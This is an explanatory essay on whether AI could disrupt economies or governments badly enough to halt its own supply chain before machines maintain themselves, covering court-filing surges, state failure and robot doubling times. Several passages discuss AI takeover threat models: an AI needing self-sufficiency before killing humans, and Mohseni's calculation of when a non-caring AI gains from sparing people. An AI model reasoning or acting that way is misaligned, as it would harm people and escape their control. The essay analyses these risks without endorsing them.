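# Could AI disrupt the economy or politics so badly that civilisation stalls before machines can maintain themselves?

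## The scenario and what it assumes

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems are computer programs, and most of the machines they run on are in data centres, large buildings full of specialised chips that draw electricity day and night. Miners, chip-factory technicians, electricians and power-station crews keep this equipment supplied and working. Many researchers expect AI to take over much of the work that people now do, and some expect it to unsettle governments. This raises the possibility that AI could disrupt human society so badly that people can no longer keep AI running.

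The AI supply chain is everything that goes into building, powering and repairing the computers that run AI. In *Self-sufficient AI*, the researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) traces it, starting with raw materials. Miners dig out quartz pure enough for semiconductors, factories turn it into silicon wafers, and lithography machines, which print circuits with light, make the wafers into chips. Builders put up data centres to hold the chips and power stations to run them. The chain has no clear boundary, and it includes even the fibre-optic cable on a telephone pole and the lorry that brings the repair crew.

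The scenario in which AI brings down this base, and itself with it, consists of five claims. All of them have to hold.

1. AI displaces human work or human authority faster than societies can adjust.
2. The disruption grows deep enough to interrupt the supply of electricity, chips and spare parts.
3. This happens before AI is self-sufficient, meaning able to keep itself going without people.
4. The interruption outlasts the existing hardware and the stocks of fuel and parts.
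5. AI therefore stops as well.

Each claim needs its own support. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that, for catastrophe scenarios in general, evidence that a failure could start is not evidence that it would spread or that nobody could recover from it. Modest doubts about each claim also make the whole scenario less likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of the five claims has a 70 per cent chance of being true once the ones before it are true. The whole scenario then has a chance of about 17 per cent, or 59 per cent if each claim has a 90 per cent chance. The outcome could still be bad if one of the claims is false. If the disruption never reaches the power grid, there may still be mass unemployment. If machines can maintain themselves before society collapses, a human collapse no longer threatens AI, and people have lost whatever protection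 their usefulness gave them.

The claim about displacement starts from the fact that people can buy things mainly because they can sell their work. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues (2025) point out that consumer spending makes up around 70 per cent of GDP in the United States, and that about 60 per cent of GDP has gone to pay for labour for over a century. They argue that AI could break the link between work and income in a way no earlier technology has. They also argue that states, which have relied on human labour and thought too, could drift away from their citizens' interests for the same reason.

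Speed matters as much as scale here because societies react to disruption. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Jedlička (2026) objects that accounts of gradual decline include only feedback that makes matters worse. He points to the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, the English farm workers who smashed threshing machines in the 1830s, and the American screenwriters whose union fought for limits on AI in 2023. He acknowledges that the early revolts often had only a short-lived effect and that today's protests are too small to halt AI. Larger protests might slow displacement enough for societies to adjust, or they might themselves become the disruption. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a break in social life caused by the expectation of superhuman AI, before any such system exists. In one version, the resulting conflict curtails AI development.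 The last claim could then come true for political reasons, even if power stations and supply chains kept working.

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) makes the fullest attempt to explain how lost jobs could lead to lost electricity. Its thought experiment is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, political resistance has blocked an adequate basic income, and fake media and surveillance have eroded public trust. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Blackouts bring down financial markets, riots follow, distrust prevents a common response, and regional conflicts grow into wider wars. The cyberattack is the weak point for anyone who wants to build the five-claim chain from this story, because unemployment and distrust make the blackout harder to recover from but do not cause it. The story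 also does not cover whether the AI systems keep running after the collapse.

Kasirzadeh also considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains worldwide. The pandemic is good evidence that disruption spreads quickly, but electricity, food supplies and governments kept working in most places, so it is poor evidence that disruption would last.

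The last two claims depend on how long the disruption lasts. Chips already in place keep computing for some time after the factories close, and operators keep generators and spare parts. A month without new supplies would cost a great deal but would not permanently stop AI. A trained AI model is a file, so it can sit on a disk through a blackout and run again when the power returns. AI "stops" in the sense that matters only if people are unable for a long time to restore the conditions for running it or for building its successors. Kulveit and colleagues, Kasirzadeh, and Jedlička each argue for only part of this chain of claims.

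### Slump, stall and collapse

"Disruption" can mean outcomes of very different severity. A slump is a deep fall in output and employment that leaves infrastructure and institutions working. A clerk might lose her job and be unable to pay her mortgage, but she still has electricity and the benefits office is still open.

A stall is a lasting halt in the progress of frontier technology, including AI, whether or not daily life breaks down. Ten years into a stall, buses may still run normally, but someone whose phone breaks buys the same model again because nobody has managed to produce a better one.

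A collapse is a lasting loss of basic services, large-scale trade and effective government over much of the world. In a collapse, a family might carry water home from the river because the pumping station has had no power for a year and no authority is left to send someone to repair it. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly define civilisational collapse as a large and persistent loss of the capacities that sustain global civilisation. They set no numerical threshold, and they distinguish how long a collapse lasts from whether recovery is possible, so a collapse could last for centuries and still be reversible.

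One of these outcomes need not lead to another. A slump can pass without affecting the most advanced technology, and in an AI-driven slump the firms doing the automating might keep investing. Law or war can cause a stall without a slump first. A collapse would very probably cause a stall, because chip-making relies on trade among many countries, though this depends on which regions escape. The five-claim scenario begins with something like a slump and ends in a stall. The hardest step to justify is the one in between, where the slump becomes so deep that supplies fail.

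### Self-sufficient AI

Whether AI would survive a collapse depends on how much it still needs people. In January 2026, Cotra of METR, which measures what AI systems can do, proposed self-sufficient AI as a milestone. This is a set of AI systems, together with the physical plant they need, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

To meet the definition, AI systems must maintain themselves and grow. Maintenance would require robots that repair power lines, replace worn-out machinery and look after the buildings that house the chips. Growth could begin with more efficient software, which could run more copies of the systems on the same chips. Once those savings ran out, the systems would have to mine, manufacture and build. Over longer periods, they would also have to find new materials as the old ones ran short and cope with the heat and pollution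 from their own industry. Cotra says today's systems lack the abilities this would take.

Self-sufficiency also depends on deployment, meaning what people have built and handed over to AI, as well as on capability. An AI system might know how to run a power station and be able to control the robots for it, while people still ran all the power stations because nobody had built the robots. If everyone died on that day, the system would have to produce and place its robots before the grid failed, though Cotra allows that it might find some inventive way through. She expects the gap between capability and deployment to be short, since companies in the AI supply chain would have strong reasons to automate themselves. The collapse scenario is a risk during this gap, when a crisis could also halt the building of robots. A forecast of what AI will be able to do therefore covers only part of what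 matters about the timing.

In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee also discuss a weaker test than full self-sufficiency, based on how many people a given population of AI systems still needs. Cotra guesses that the number today is tens of millions. She would like researchers to map the whole supply chain and track the number as it falls. She would also ask what kind of people are needed, because specialists who know the quirks of a particular chip-making machine are hard to replace, whereas an AI system could direct unskilled workers through earpieces and cameras. Lee agrees that this arrangement could become possible a decade or more before robots can do everything, but he doubts that a few thousand people could ever be enough. He argues that the jobs robots cannot finish are scattered across the world, so if a mine in Chile needs a person for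 the last one per cent of the work, that person has to be in Chile.

The weaker milestone fits the collapse scenario better than the full one. Cotra defines full self-sufficiency for a world in which everyone is dead, but a collapse would leave many people alive. If AI still needed tens of millions of workers in dozens of countries, a breakdown of trade and government could cut it off from them even if nearly all of them survived. But a company or an army might be able to keep a few guarded sites running while the country around them collapsed, and that could be enough if AI needed only ten thousand workers at those sites. AI could therefore survive a collapse well before it was fully self-sufficient, so the collapse would have to come earlier than Cotra's definition suggests.

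People can also come to depend on AI. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) describes a scenario in which AI completely automates the economy and then stops working. People are left with factories they can neither operate nor understand, and have to rebuild through their own physical and mental work, possibly from a primitive level and amid violent conflict.

### Unplanned disruption and takeover

Nobody in the five-claim scenario wants the outcome. Firms cut staff to save money, officials hand decisions to software because it is quicker, and these choices together cause the damage. *TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy of large-scale risks from AI, calls this "diffusion of responsibility": automated processes can harm a society even when no one in particular is responsible for them. In an AI takeover, by contrast, AI systems pursue goals of their own and deliberately seize control from people. Kasirzadeh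 makes a related distinction between "decisive" risks, which cause one abrupt catastrophe, and "accumulative" ones, which build up from smaller harms until some trigger sets off a collapse. The categories can mix, as in her own story, where an unplanned build-up ends with a deliberate cyberattack.

The distinction matters because an AI system that planned a takeover would have a reason to protect its supply chain. Cotra observes that such systems would have to become self-sufficient before killing everyone, or they would destroy themselves too, although they might rule over people while still depending on them for physical work. In an unplanned disruption, nobody is weighing that risk, and the supply chain can fail simply because nobody is looking after the whole of it.

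The claim that an AI-caused collapse would be "self-limiting", or would remove its own cause, can mean three things. One is that the collapse would limit AI development, since nobody can build or run new systems without chips and electricity. The five-claim scenario ends with this kind of limit.

Another assumption is that the collapse would limit the harm to people. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) gives an example in a mathematical model of human and AI populations. AI systems that share the same software and equipment can fail together, and people then restore some of them. If AI cannot restore itself, a shrinking human population restores fewer systems, AI becomes scarcer with each shock, and its harmful influence on people weakens. Under the model's assumptions, AI can therefore never drive human numbers to zero, but this result still allows for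 a world with a small number of survivors and no working institutions.

The remaining sense is deterrence, in which an AI system that needs people has a reason not to ruin them. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, works out when this holds for an AI that cares nothing for human welfare. Let θ be the fraction of its full productivity that the AI would keep if people stopped contributing, so that θ = 0 means complete dependence and θ = 1 complete independence. If the AI takes all resources, it gets θ of its maximum output, and if it leaves people a share x, large enough to keep them working, it gets 1 − x of that maximum. It therefore gains from keeping people only while 1 − x is greater than θ. If people need 30 per cent of resources to go on working and to be as well off as they were before AI, the AI has a selfish reason to leave them that much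 only while it would produce less than 70 per cent of its maximum alone. Mohseni assumes that θ rises as AI grows more capable, and names two developments that would end the dependence: AI that can do all human work, and robots that can run the whole supply chain for computing without people. Because the argument applies to an agent that weighs its options, it gives no protection against a collapse that nobody chose.

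### The three main views

Opinion is divided on whether severe disruption or self-sufficient AI would come first. The economist Samuel Hammond expects governments and other institutions to break down first, because AI spreads faster than they can adapt. Cotra thinks it more likely than not that AI will be self-sufficient within ten years, which would leave little time for a collapse to happen while AI still depends on people. Lee, who puts the chance of self-sufficiency below 10 per cent even within twenty years, expects people and robots to work side by side for a long time, with machines displacing workers and becoming independent only slowly.

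## The case that governments and institutions fail first

Samuel Hammond, chief economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, does not want to pause AI development, but he thinks it could break the state. In *The Order of AI Risks Matters*, which the think tank published in 2023, he argues that the main danger comes before superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Governments could collapse before then, leaving nobody in a position to manage what follows.

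The argument requires only AI that matches the best human experts. A surgeon or a tax lawyer takes decades to raise and train, but a company can run as many copies of a working AI system as its computers allow. Hammond imagines billions of these artificial workers and refers to the Solow model, a standard account of economic growth in which doubling both labour and capital (machines, buildings and equipment) doubles output. Copying supplies the labour, so capital becomes the limit on output. He expects states to fail when "5000 years of economic history get compressed into a couple months".

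That speed is hard to reconcile with the limit on capital, because power stations and chip factories take years to build. Hammond's own scenario, from later the same year, is slower, running from 2024 into the 2040s, and makes the stronger argument. He also thinks AI will start to overwhelm institutions before it reaches human level, so they could be in trouble even if the billions of artificial workers arrive late.

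The order of events matters to him because the same legislatures, agencies and courts would have to deal with both stages. If people mishandle superintelligence, he argues, it will probably be because they mishandled the weaker systems that came first. Smarter AI may not be able to repair the damage later. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that people cannot always leave problems such as new weapons of mass destruction and AI-enabled autocracy to future AI systems.

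### How AI could overload a state

Hammond describes the mechanisms in *AI and Leviathan*, a series of essays from the Foundation for American Innovation (2023). "Leviathan" is Thomas Hobbes's name for the sovereign state. The series opens with a thought experiment in which everyone suddenly has cheap glasses that see through walls and clothing. Homes and offices no longer give people privacy, even though nobody has broken in. People could give up their privacy, line their walls with lead, or ask the government to ban the glasses and search for them. They could not rely on an agreement to leave the glasses alone, because each person would be tempted to break it.

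AI gives people similar powers. It can identify someone by the way they walk, or work out what they are typing from the sound of the keys. Most people would not misuse such tools, but Hammond points out that 19 men changed airport security for everyone with the attacks of 11 September 2001. If AI spreads such risks to shops and parks, more places will need security like an airport's. He expects private owners to provide much of it, because constitutions restrict what governments may do. In the United States, the Fifth Amendment would protect a suspect from an AI lie detector, but most private organisations would be free to use one on their customers.

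Easier monitoring has strengthened states in the past. Hammond cites the economists Nicola Mastrorocco and Edoardo Teso, who found that the US federal bureaucracy grew between 1817 and 1905 as railways and the telegraph made it easier for politicians to keep watch on distant officials. Hammond expects the opposite this time because of the legal restrictions and because private firms are adopting AI much faster than governments. The second reason would not apply to a government that adopted AI quickly.

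Automated filings are a more direct threat. Writing to an agency or suing a neighbour used to take time and skill, which kept the number of cases down. In the Center for Humane Technology's interview *The Narrow Path*, Hammond compares the coming surge in filings to a denial-of-service attack, which disables a website by sending it more requests than it can answer. If everyone has an AI lawyer, the courts could stop functioning even if every claim is lawful and made in good faith. His scenario in *AI and Leviathan* places this in 2032 to 2035, when judges start to sort disputes by type and businesses take theirs to private arbitrators that use AI.

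Private companies could also take over the work of public regulators. City taxi commissions used to vouch for drivers by licensing them, and then Uber and Lyft offered passengers ratings and tracking instead. By Hammond's figures, taxis' share of trips in markets like New York City fell from about 90 per cent to about 10 per cent in five years. He expects something similar in food safety, workplace inspection and commercial law. The taxi case shows how quickly a public body can lose much of its role, but New Yorkers could still get a ride. Where a private replacement works, it makes a collapse less likely, although it may not serve people who cannot pay.

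Governments also depend on people accepting their decisions. In Hammond's scenario, AI-generated content fills the internet and people no longer agree on what is happening. Families leave public schools for AI tutors, and neighbourhoods buy their own drones and cameras, so they have less reason to care whether public services work. Gradual Disempowerment describes the reverse, with states drifting away from their citizens.

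Lost tax revenue would make all these problems harder to fix. Hammond expects income to shift from workers to the owners of capital, and AI accountants to make tax returns so complicated that the authorities can check very few of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, wages make up 60 per cent of output and profits 40 per cent, and the state taxes wages at 30 per cent and profits at 15 per cent. It collects 24 per cent of output. If the wage share falls to 40 per cent and output stays the same, it collects only 21 per cent, just as more people need benefits. Output would have to grow by about 14 per cent to restore the lost revenue.

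In Hammond's scenario, growth exceeds 5 per cent a year by the late 2030s, which would make up for that loss within three years. The state could also raise its tax on profits. Losing tax revenue is therefore most dangerous if wages fall while output stagnates, as in some models of falling demand, or if owners can hide their profits.

### Which kind of state failure would cut the power?

Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, describe two opposite ways AI could ruin a free state. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI at least as good as the top tenth of skilled adults across a wide range of mental tasks. The argument builds on the "narrow corridor" of the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who hold that liberty survives only while the state and society keep each other in balance. A state that grows too powerful becomes a "despotic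 Leviathan", while one too weak to keep order or provide basic services becomes an "absent Leviathan".

AI could create a despotic state by making surveillance and punishment cheap. Bullock and colleagues give the example of Tesla's self-driving software, which had learned from human drivers to roll slowly through stop signs at empty junctions. Police officers often let people do this, but US regulators required a recall in 2022. A government that could watch everyone might enforce every law just as strictly. *Liberalism Forever*, an interview from the research organisation Forethought, adds that loyal AI officials and soldiers could free a ruler from needing human supporters. Rose Hadshar of Forethought argues in an interview with Qureshi that power could become extremely concentrated without any coup, because checks and balances were developed to work at human speed.

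An absent state could arise if citizens, companies and criminals adopt AI faster than officials do. With billions of AI agents acting for their users, officials might lose track of economic activity. Bullock and colleagues warn that malicious groups could also use AI to undermine elections or organise insurgencies.

A despotic state would have good reason to keep electricity flowing, since its surveillance would depend on it. Its rulers might halt AI research or start a war, but they would probably not let the grid decay. The lack of a working state is a greater threat to infrastructure. A transmission line may run through dozens of districts, and somebody has to settle disputes over the land, pay for repairs after a storm and stop thieves from stripping the copper.

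Even so, the absence of a working state does not lead to a stall in Hammond's scenario. By the 2040s, only a patchwork of small self-governing jurisdictions keeps the United States from being a failed state, and militias threaten the countryside. Private companies protect the richer towns, which generate their own power. AI researchers keep working in Solano County, California, where they finish an enormous computing cluster and prepare to switch on a superintelligence. Hammond wrote the scenario to show that nobody would be left to stop them. To change the scenario so that AI stops too, one would have to explain why the private owners of power stations and chip factories could not keep them running. AI development continues in Hammond's version partly because he assumes cheap local energy and robot labour, which may not exist when a real government fails.

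### The printing press and the Arab Spring

Hammond's main historical comparison is with the printing press, which reached Europe in the mid-fifteenth century, nearly two hundred years before the English Civil War began in 1642. He attributes the gap to the slow growth of printing, since the number of printed works took off only around the time of the war. Dissenters could then find one another, and Parliament and the Crown argued in print over who had the right to rule. He acknowledges that the war had many causes, and printing alone cannot explain why it broke out when it did.

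Hammond gives no figures for harvests, trade or manufacturing, so his account cannot show how far production fell. The presses kept working because Royalist and parliamentary England each needed only a wooden press, paper and a few trained people to print pamphlets, and the breakdown of censorship made printing easier. A chip factory depends on suppliers around the world and could not carry on like that in a divided country. The long-run result also complicates the comparison, since Bullock and colleagues note that printing helped officials to keep records, which laid some of the groundwork for the centralised states that emerged from the religious wars.

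The Arab Spring of 2011 moved far more quickly. Tunisia's president fled about four weeks after protests began, and Egypt's resigned after 18 days of demonstrations. Hammond argues that weaker states fell because they could not cope with people who could suddenly organise online, while China saw the danger and tightened its control of the internet. Corruption, prices and the loyalty of each country's army also mattered, so this case does not show how much technology contributed on its own.

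Production suffered most where the protests turned into war. Libya's oil output fell almost to zero during the fighting in 2011, but most of it returned within about a year. In Egypt, the government shut down the internet for several days to stop the protesters. A government under threat can therefore damage infrastructure that its opponents have left alone. Neither country had factories that the rest of the world depended on for a vital technology, so their upheavals were a much milder test than the failure of a major chip-making state would be.

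### What has happened so far

The best evidence that AI is straining institutions comes from courts. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, studied more than 4.5 million civil cases in US federal courts, excluding those brought by prisoners. For almost two decades, people without lawyers brought or defended about 11 per cent of the cases. In the 2025 fiscal year their share reached 16.8 per cent, or 41,490 cases, up from an average of about 23,200 before 2023. Almost all the growth came from plaintiffs. eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026) counts 29,323 such cases for 2026 as of May. If that figure follows the fiscal year, which begins in October, the yearly pace is between 44,000 and 50,000.

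The cases also generate more work. Shah and Levy counted docket entries, which are the motions, orders and other steps that a court records in a case. By the spring of 2025, self-represented cases were producing 23.3 entries each in their first 180 days, up from 16.9. Because there were also more cases, the total for each court had risen by 158 per cent. Courts still kept up, closing as large a share of these cases within 180 days as they had before the pandemic. The figures do not measure how much extra staff time this took or whether judges could give each case less care.

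Several details suggest that AI was a cause. The increase was concentrated in case types such as civil rights and consumer credit, where much of the work is writing a clear complaint, and was almost absent from patent and securities cases. Shah and Levy also ran an AI-text detector on 1,600 complaints. It flagged 1 per cent of those from 2023 and 18 per cent of those from early 2026, and wrongly flagged only one of 800 complaints written before AI writing tools existed. Shah and Levy do not claim to have proved that AI caused the surge, because everyone gained access to it at once, leaving no unaffected group for comparison. *The New Pro Se*, a separate analysis of about 2.8 million federal filings, finds almost the same rise in the share of people suing without a lawyer, from 11.33 to 16.94 per cent. But it covers the same courts over much the same period, so it adds little independent evidence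 that AI was the cause.

Local courts may face more pressure, because suing there is simpler and cheaper. A Stanford study found signs of AI use in more than a third of this year's civil lawsuits, excluding debt collection, in California's Santa Clara and San Francisco counties, according to KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers*.

Mixnews' *Немецкие суды захлестнула волна исков, подготовленных с помощью ИИ* (2026), citing the tabloid *Bild*, reports that disputes over social benefits rose by 80 per cent within a year in the German state of Baden-Württemberg, and that lawsuits over benefits rose by 60 per cent in Bavaria in the first half of 2026. These figures are second-hand, and a change in benefit rules or in the number of claimants, rather than AI, could account for part of the increases.

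People without lawyers are filing more cases but still very rarely win, Levy told MLex in *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*. Hindustan Times' *Why using chatbot as your lawyer is risky move* describes unsuccessful claimants in Australia taking their cases on to the Federal Court, so one weak claim can take up the time of two sets of judges. Precedents invented by AI add to the courts' work. Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* cites a database with 574 US cases involving AI errors in the first half of 2026, more than the 526 in all of 2025. Part of that increase may have come from judges learning to look for these errors.

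The warnings go well beyond these measurements. Law360's *Glut Of AI Filings Bogs Down Courts' Workload* quotes the law professor Yonathan Arbel, who calls the strain "a code red for the legal system", and a Washington state judge who says one person can now file ten motions in 20 minutes. The article acknowledges that it is hard to tell how much of the workload is due to AI. In *Judges Warn That AI-Generated Lawslop Is Getting So Bad*, Wilkins (2026) reports that three Florida judges rebuked a family lawyer for using AI to produce frivolous arguments. These accounts show what judges are experiencing, but so far the federal figures show heavier dockets without slower cases.

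The evidence on government agencies is mainly testimony. TechRadar's *'Everyone's got a free lawyer'* describes British councils and other public bodies struggling with long, repetitive complaints, including one of about 200 pages. A caseworker for a member of Parliament estimates that half the emails her office receives involve AI. Hammond predicted that AI lobbyists would flood the US Congress between 2028 and 2031. An email from a constituent with a real grievance differs from a lobbyist's campaign, but it takes just as long to answer.

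The evidence is even thinner for elections and public order. Bullock and colleagues describe election interference and AI-assisted insurgency as dangers but have not measured either. Hadshar worries that elections could continue but stop mattering, which would be difficult to detect in turnout or vote counts. Jedlička acknowledges that protests against AI remain small. Governments have more paperwork, but these sources do not show that AI has made any country as a whole harder to govern.

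### States can use AI too

Some remedies need little technology. Germany's justice ministry is considering limits on the length of court documents, and British public bodies are looking at word limits and standard forms. A page limit costs a court almost nothing, and a chatbot can meet it as easily as a person can. Officials can also use AI themselves. The German ministry is considering AI tools to shorten overlong submissions, some British councils already use AI to summarise documents, and US courts are testing AI in debt-collection cases.

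AI could also help recover lost tax revenue. Bullock and colleagues describe an automated US system that audits people who claim a tax credit for low earners, partly because their returns are simple enough for it to process. More capable systems could examine the complicated returns of the rich, where Hammond expects income to disappear. Bullock and colleagues also cite an inventory of more than 1,000 uses of AI in the US federal government. Most of these provide data or help officials make decisions, so they speed up existing work without replacing the procedures around it.

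Government procedures can limit the benefits of AI even when the tools work well. In one field evaluation that Bullock and colleagues cite, a model identified fraudulent companies, and inspectors confirmed that the companies did not exist. The tax department was still slow and inconsistent in following up, because it had no clear process for acting on the warnings. Similarly, Hammond argues that even with excellent AI tools, officials at the US Food and Drug Administration could not drop clinical trials that the law requires. Congress would have to change the law, and he doubts that it could do so quickly enough in every field at once.

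*Liberalism Forever* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) is more optimistic, arguing that pessimists underestimate the institutional dynamics that have helped liberal societies (democracies with market economies) survive despite similar predictions of crisis. The history of the welfare state supports this view. When industrialisation led to unrest and socialist movements, democracies responded with social insurance and collective bargaining. That response took decades, however, so it is only limited evidence that governments can adapt quickly, and Hammond's argument depends on AI giving them much less time.

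States will also fare differently. In an interview for Forethought, Hammond discusses Estonia as a model for other countries. Its government runs partly as digital services that other software can use directly. He expects countries that follow Estonia to remain open and well governed, while others become police states or fail. This makes a simultaneous collapse of governments around the world less likely, but a single country's failure could still halt the AI supply chain if its factories were essential.

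### Telling failure from change

Public institutions can change a great deal without failing. If arbitrators take over most commercial disputes, courts will lose business, but companies will still be able to settle their disputes. It would be worrying if cases kept taking longer even after courts had limited filings and started using AI, and no private system could take the people they turned away. It would be worse if nobody enforced judges' rulings.

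The public finance figures to watch are total revenue as a share of output and the proportion of tax returns that officials can check. Governments could manage a fall in wage taxes if they passed new taxes on capital and collected them. If the money never arrived, or if regions began to keep it, the state would be losing the means to pay its police and repair crews. It would be a similar warning if a leader who lost an election refused to leave office and the security forces ignored a court order to remove him.

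For AI, the most important signs of political failure would appear in the power grid. Engineers might take longer than they used to to repair the same amount of storm damage, because they couldn't get permission to cross private land or because the utility couldn't pay them or buy replacement transformers. A court backlog might last for years without interrupting the electricity supply. But if repair times kept rising across a whole region and no company or neighbouring government stepped in, political failure would have begun to affect the machines.

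## The case that machines soon maintain and reproduce themselves

A failing state can stop AI only while AI still needs people to repair power lines. In January 2026 Cotra forecast that self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and was more likely than not to exist within ten.

Her ten-year figure assumes that companies automate software and physical work at the same time. If developers perfected the software before turning to factories, they would probably miss that date. In her debate with Lee, she says people are already attempting both. AI companies use their models in their own research. Robotics researchers train machines by imitation, using recordings of people doing a task, and by reinforcement learning, which rewards a machine for success over many attempts. She expects earlier systems to be running much of the supply chain by the time AI can run all of it, and swapping in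 a better model would be quick.

She also thinks chip makers have a strong profit motive to automate. AI companies already want more chips than TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, can comfortably supply, and automation could let chip makers open plants in countries that lack trained staff. Lee agrees that more plants would be profitable, but he doubts that a shortage of routine labour is preventing them. He suspects that machines already do most of the routine work in a chip factory, and that the remaining work depends on know-how nobody has written down. If he is right, replacing the staff would save some wages without producing many more chips.

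The profit motive is weaker further up the supply chain, where a small firm might make one kind of valve. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to fill these gaps. Programmers once automated chess and arithmetic separately, but language models learned to write code, hold conversations and answer history questions at around the same time because their training covered them all. She thinks physical work will follow the same pattern.

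Humanoid robots already exist in the tens of thousands, but Cotra agrees that they are not very useful yet. She leans towards blaming their control software more than their bodies. This matters for timing because a company can copy new software to every robot it has already built, but would have to replace bad hands on each one. Lee thinks the bodies are also far from good enough. Cotra says she would push her forecast back if general-purpose robotics stagnated over the next few years.

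She also allows for a route that does not depend on robots. Highly capable AI in a data centre might direct people or robots in laboratory experiments and develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. There is little evidence on how likely this is. If this route worked, the number of robots would be a poor guide to how close AI is to independence.

### Three stages of an industrial explosion

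Cotra's forecast requires only that AI can maintain itself and grow, and leaves open how fast it would grow. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar discuss the speed of growth in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they describe as a rough research note. An industrial explosion is very fast growth in physical production once robots and automated factories can build more of themselves. They expect it to follow a similar acceleration in software, because a company can run millions of copies of an AI model as soon as it has trained one, but would need years to build millions of robots.

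In the first stage, AI directs human workers through cameras and earpieces. It might warn a welder that the metal is too hot, or plan the work of the whole factory. This stage needs no new robots, so it could start early.

Davidson and Hadshar multiply three gains to estimate that AI directing human workers could raise physical output about tenfold. The best workers in a firm are 1.5 to 2 times as productive as the average, so good instructions might double what each worker produces. The best firms are about three times as productive as the average firm, so better organisation might triple output. Office workers whose jobs AI had taken could move into manual work, which might double output again. The product is 2 × 3 × 2 = 12, which they round to 10. A later edition of *The Industrial Explosion* suggests this increase could happen within a few years.

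The multiplication probably overstates the gain. A top firm is productive partly because it employs good workers, so the first two factors overlap. If the factor of three included the better workers, the total would be six. The estimate also leaves out equipment and materials. A lorry factory with twice as many welders still has the same presses, and it cannot build ten times as many lorries without much more steel and electricity.

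In the second stage, robots replace the human workers. The factories could together reproduce the whole system, though no single robot would build a copy of itself. For example, one factory would make motors, and another would make the machine tools for the motor factory. Many of the first robots might be humanoid because existing equipment suits human bodies, but engineers could later redesign both the robots and the equipment.

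The third stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build larger objects. Small things can copy themselves faster than large ones. Some bacteria double in hours, fruit-fly populations can double in days, and rat populations need about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar use the animals as a guide to the maximum speed, arguing that bacteria may be too simple to build complex machinery. *When will AI transform the physical world?*, by Davidson and MacAskill, discusses the case for weekly doublings and the limits that natural resources would set. The comparison with animals shows that physics permits fast reproduction, but not that anyone could engineer machines that reproduce as fast as fruit flies and can also build power stations. The argument for early self-sufficiency does not depend on this stage.

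### How long would robots take to double?

The robot doubling time is the time an automated industrial base needs to produce as many robots and machines as it already has. Davidson and Hadshar estimate it in two ways, both times assuming today's physical technology and plentiful AI to control the machines.

Davidson and Hadshar's first method starts from American manufacturing, which in 2022 added about $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. If all that value took the form of new buildings and equipment, the sector would need 5.4 ÷ 2.6, or about two years, to double its stock of them. Doubling could take longer, because factories can take more than a year to build and people currently supply much of the labour. But automated plants could run at night, and better management by AI might shorten the time by a factor of two to four. Davidson and Hadshar conclude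 that doubling would take roughly a year or less.

The second method is to estimate how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that runs day and night works three times as many hours, and if AI controls it as well as the best workers control their own bodies, it does twice as much per hour. Its work is then worth 40,000 × 3 × 2 = $240,000 a year. If the robot costs $100,000, it pays for itself in about five months.

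That is too fast, because the price of a robot today covers only a small share of the cost of the factory that made it. The owner spreads the cost of the building over perhaps ten years, but a robot population that doubled every few months would constantly need new factories. Building them in weeks would also be very expensive. These corrections raise the estimate to between one and two years. Davidson and Hadshar then halve it, assuming that human mental work makes up half the cost of a robot and that AI could do this work almost for free.

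They are less confident in this second answer. In the main text they settle on a doubling time on the order of a year, but in the appendix they end with "a few years". For comparison, the number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double, while solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have at times doubled about every two years.

The doubling time could shrink as manufacturers gain experience. Across the whole economy, costs halve after production doubles about three times. If the doubling time for robots started at one year and fell at the same rate, the first three doublings would take three years, the next three 18 months and the three after that nine months. The total would never reach six years, however many doublings followed. The forecast is therefore highly sensitive to the learning rate, and it would fail if one essential component, such as a power transformer,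 became cheaper more slowly than the rest.

Both methods value output at today's prices, but an hour of manual work would be worth much less once there were millions of robots. The first method also leaves out the mines and power stations that supply the factories. A better calculation would track physical goods through the whole economy.

### What happens when labour is free

Damon Binder, a senior researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, attempts this with input-output tables in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). Binder discussed the work with Fin Moorhouse of Forethought in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026).

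An input-output table records what each industry buys from every other industry. One entry might show how many cents of electricity go into a dollar's worth of aluminium. Companion tables record the equipment and buildings each industry owns and how fast they wear out. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s and used it in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950. His projection came within a couple of percentage points, though predicting an economy without workers is much harder.

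An example with invented numbers shows how the calculation works. A country has only two industries, workshops and power stations, and 100 machines. Sixty of the machines are in workshops, where each builds two new machines a year, making 120. Each new machine takes 10 megawatt-hours of electricity to build, so the workshops need 1,200 megawatt-hours a year. The other 40 machines are in power stations and generate 30 megawatt-hours each, which is exactly enough. A fifth of the country's machines wear out every year, so 20 of the new ones are replacements and the other 100 bring the total to 200. If the country keeps the same split between workshops and power stations, it will have 400 machines a year later.

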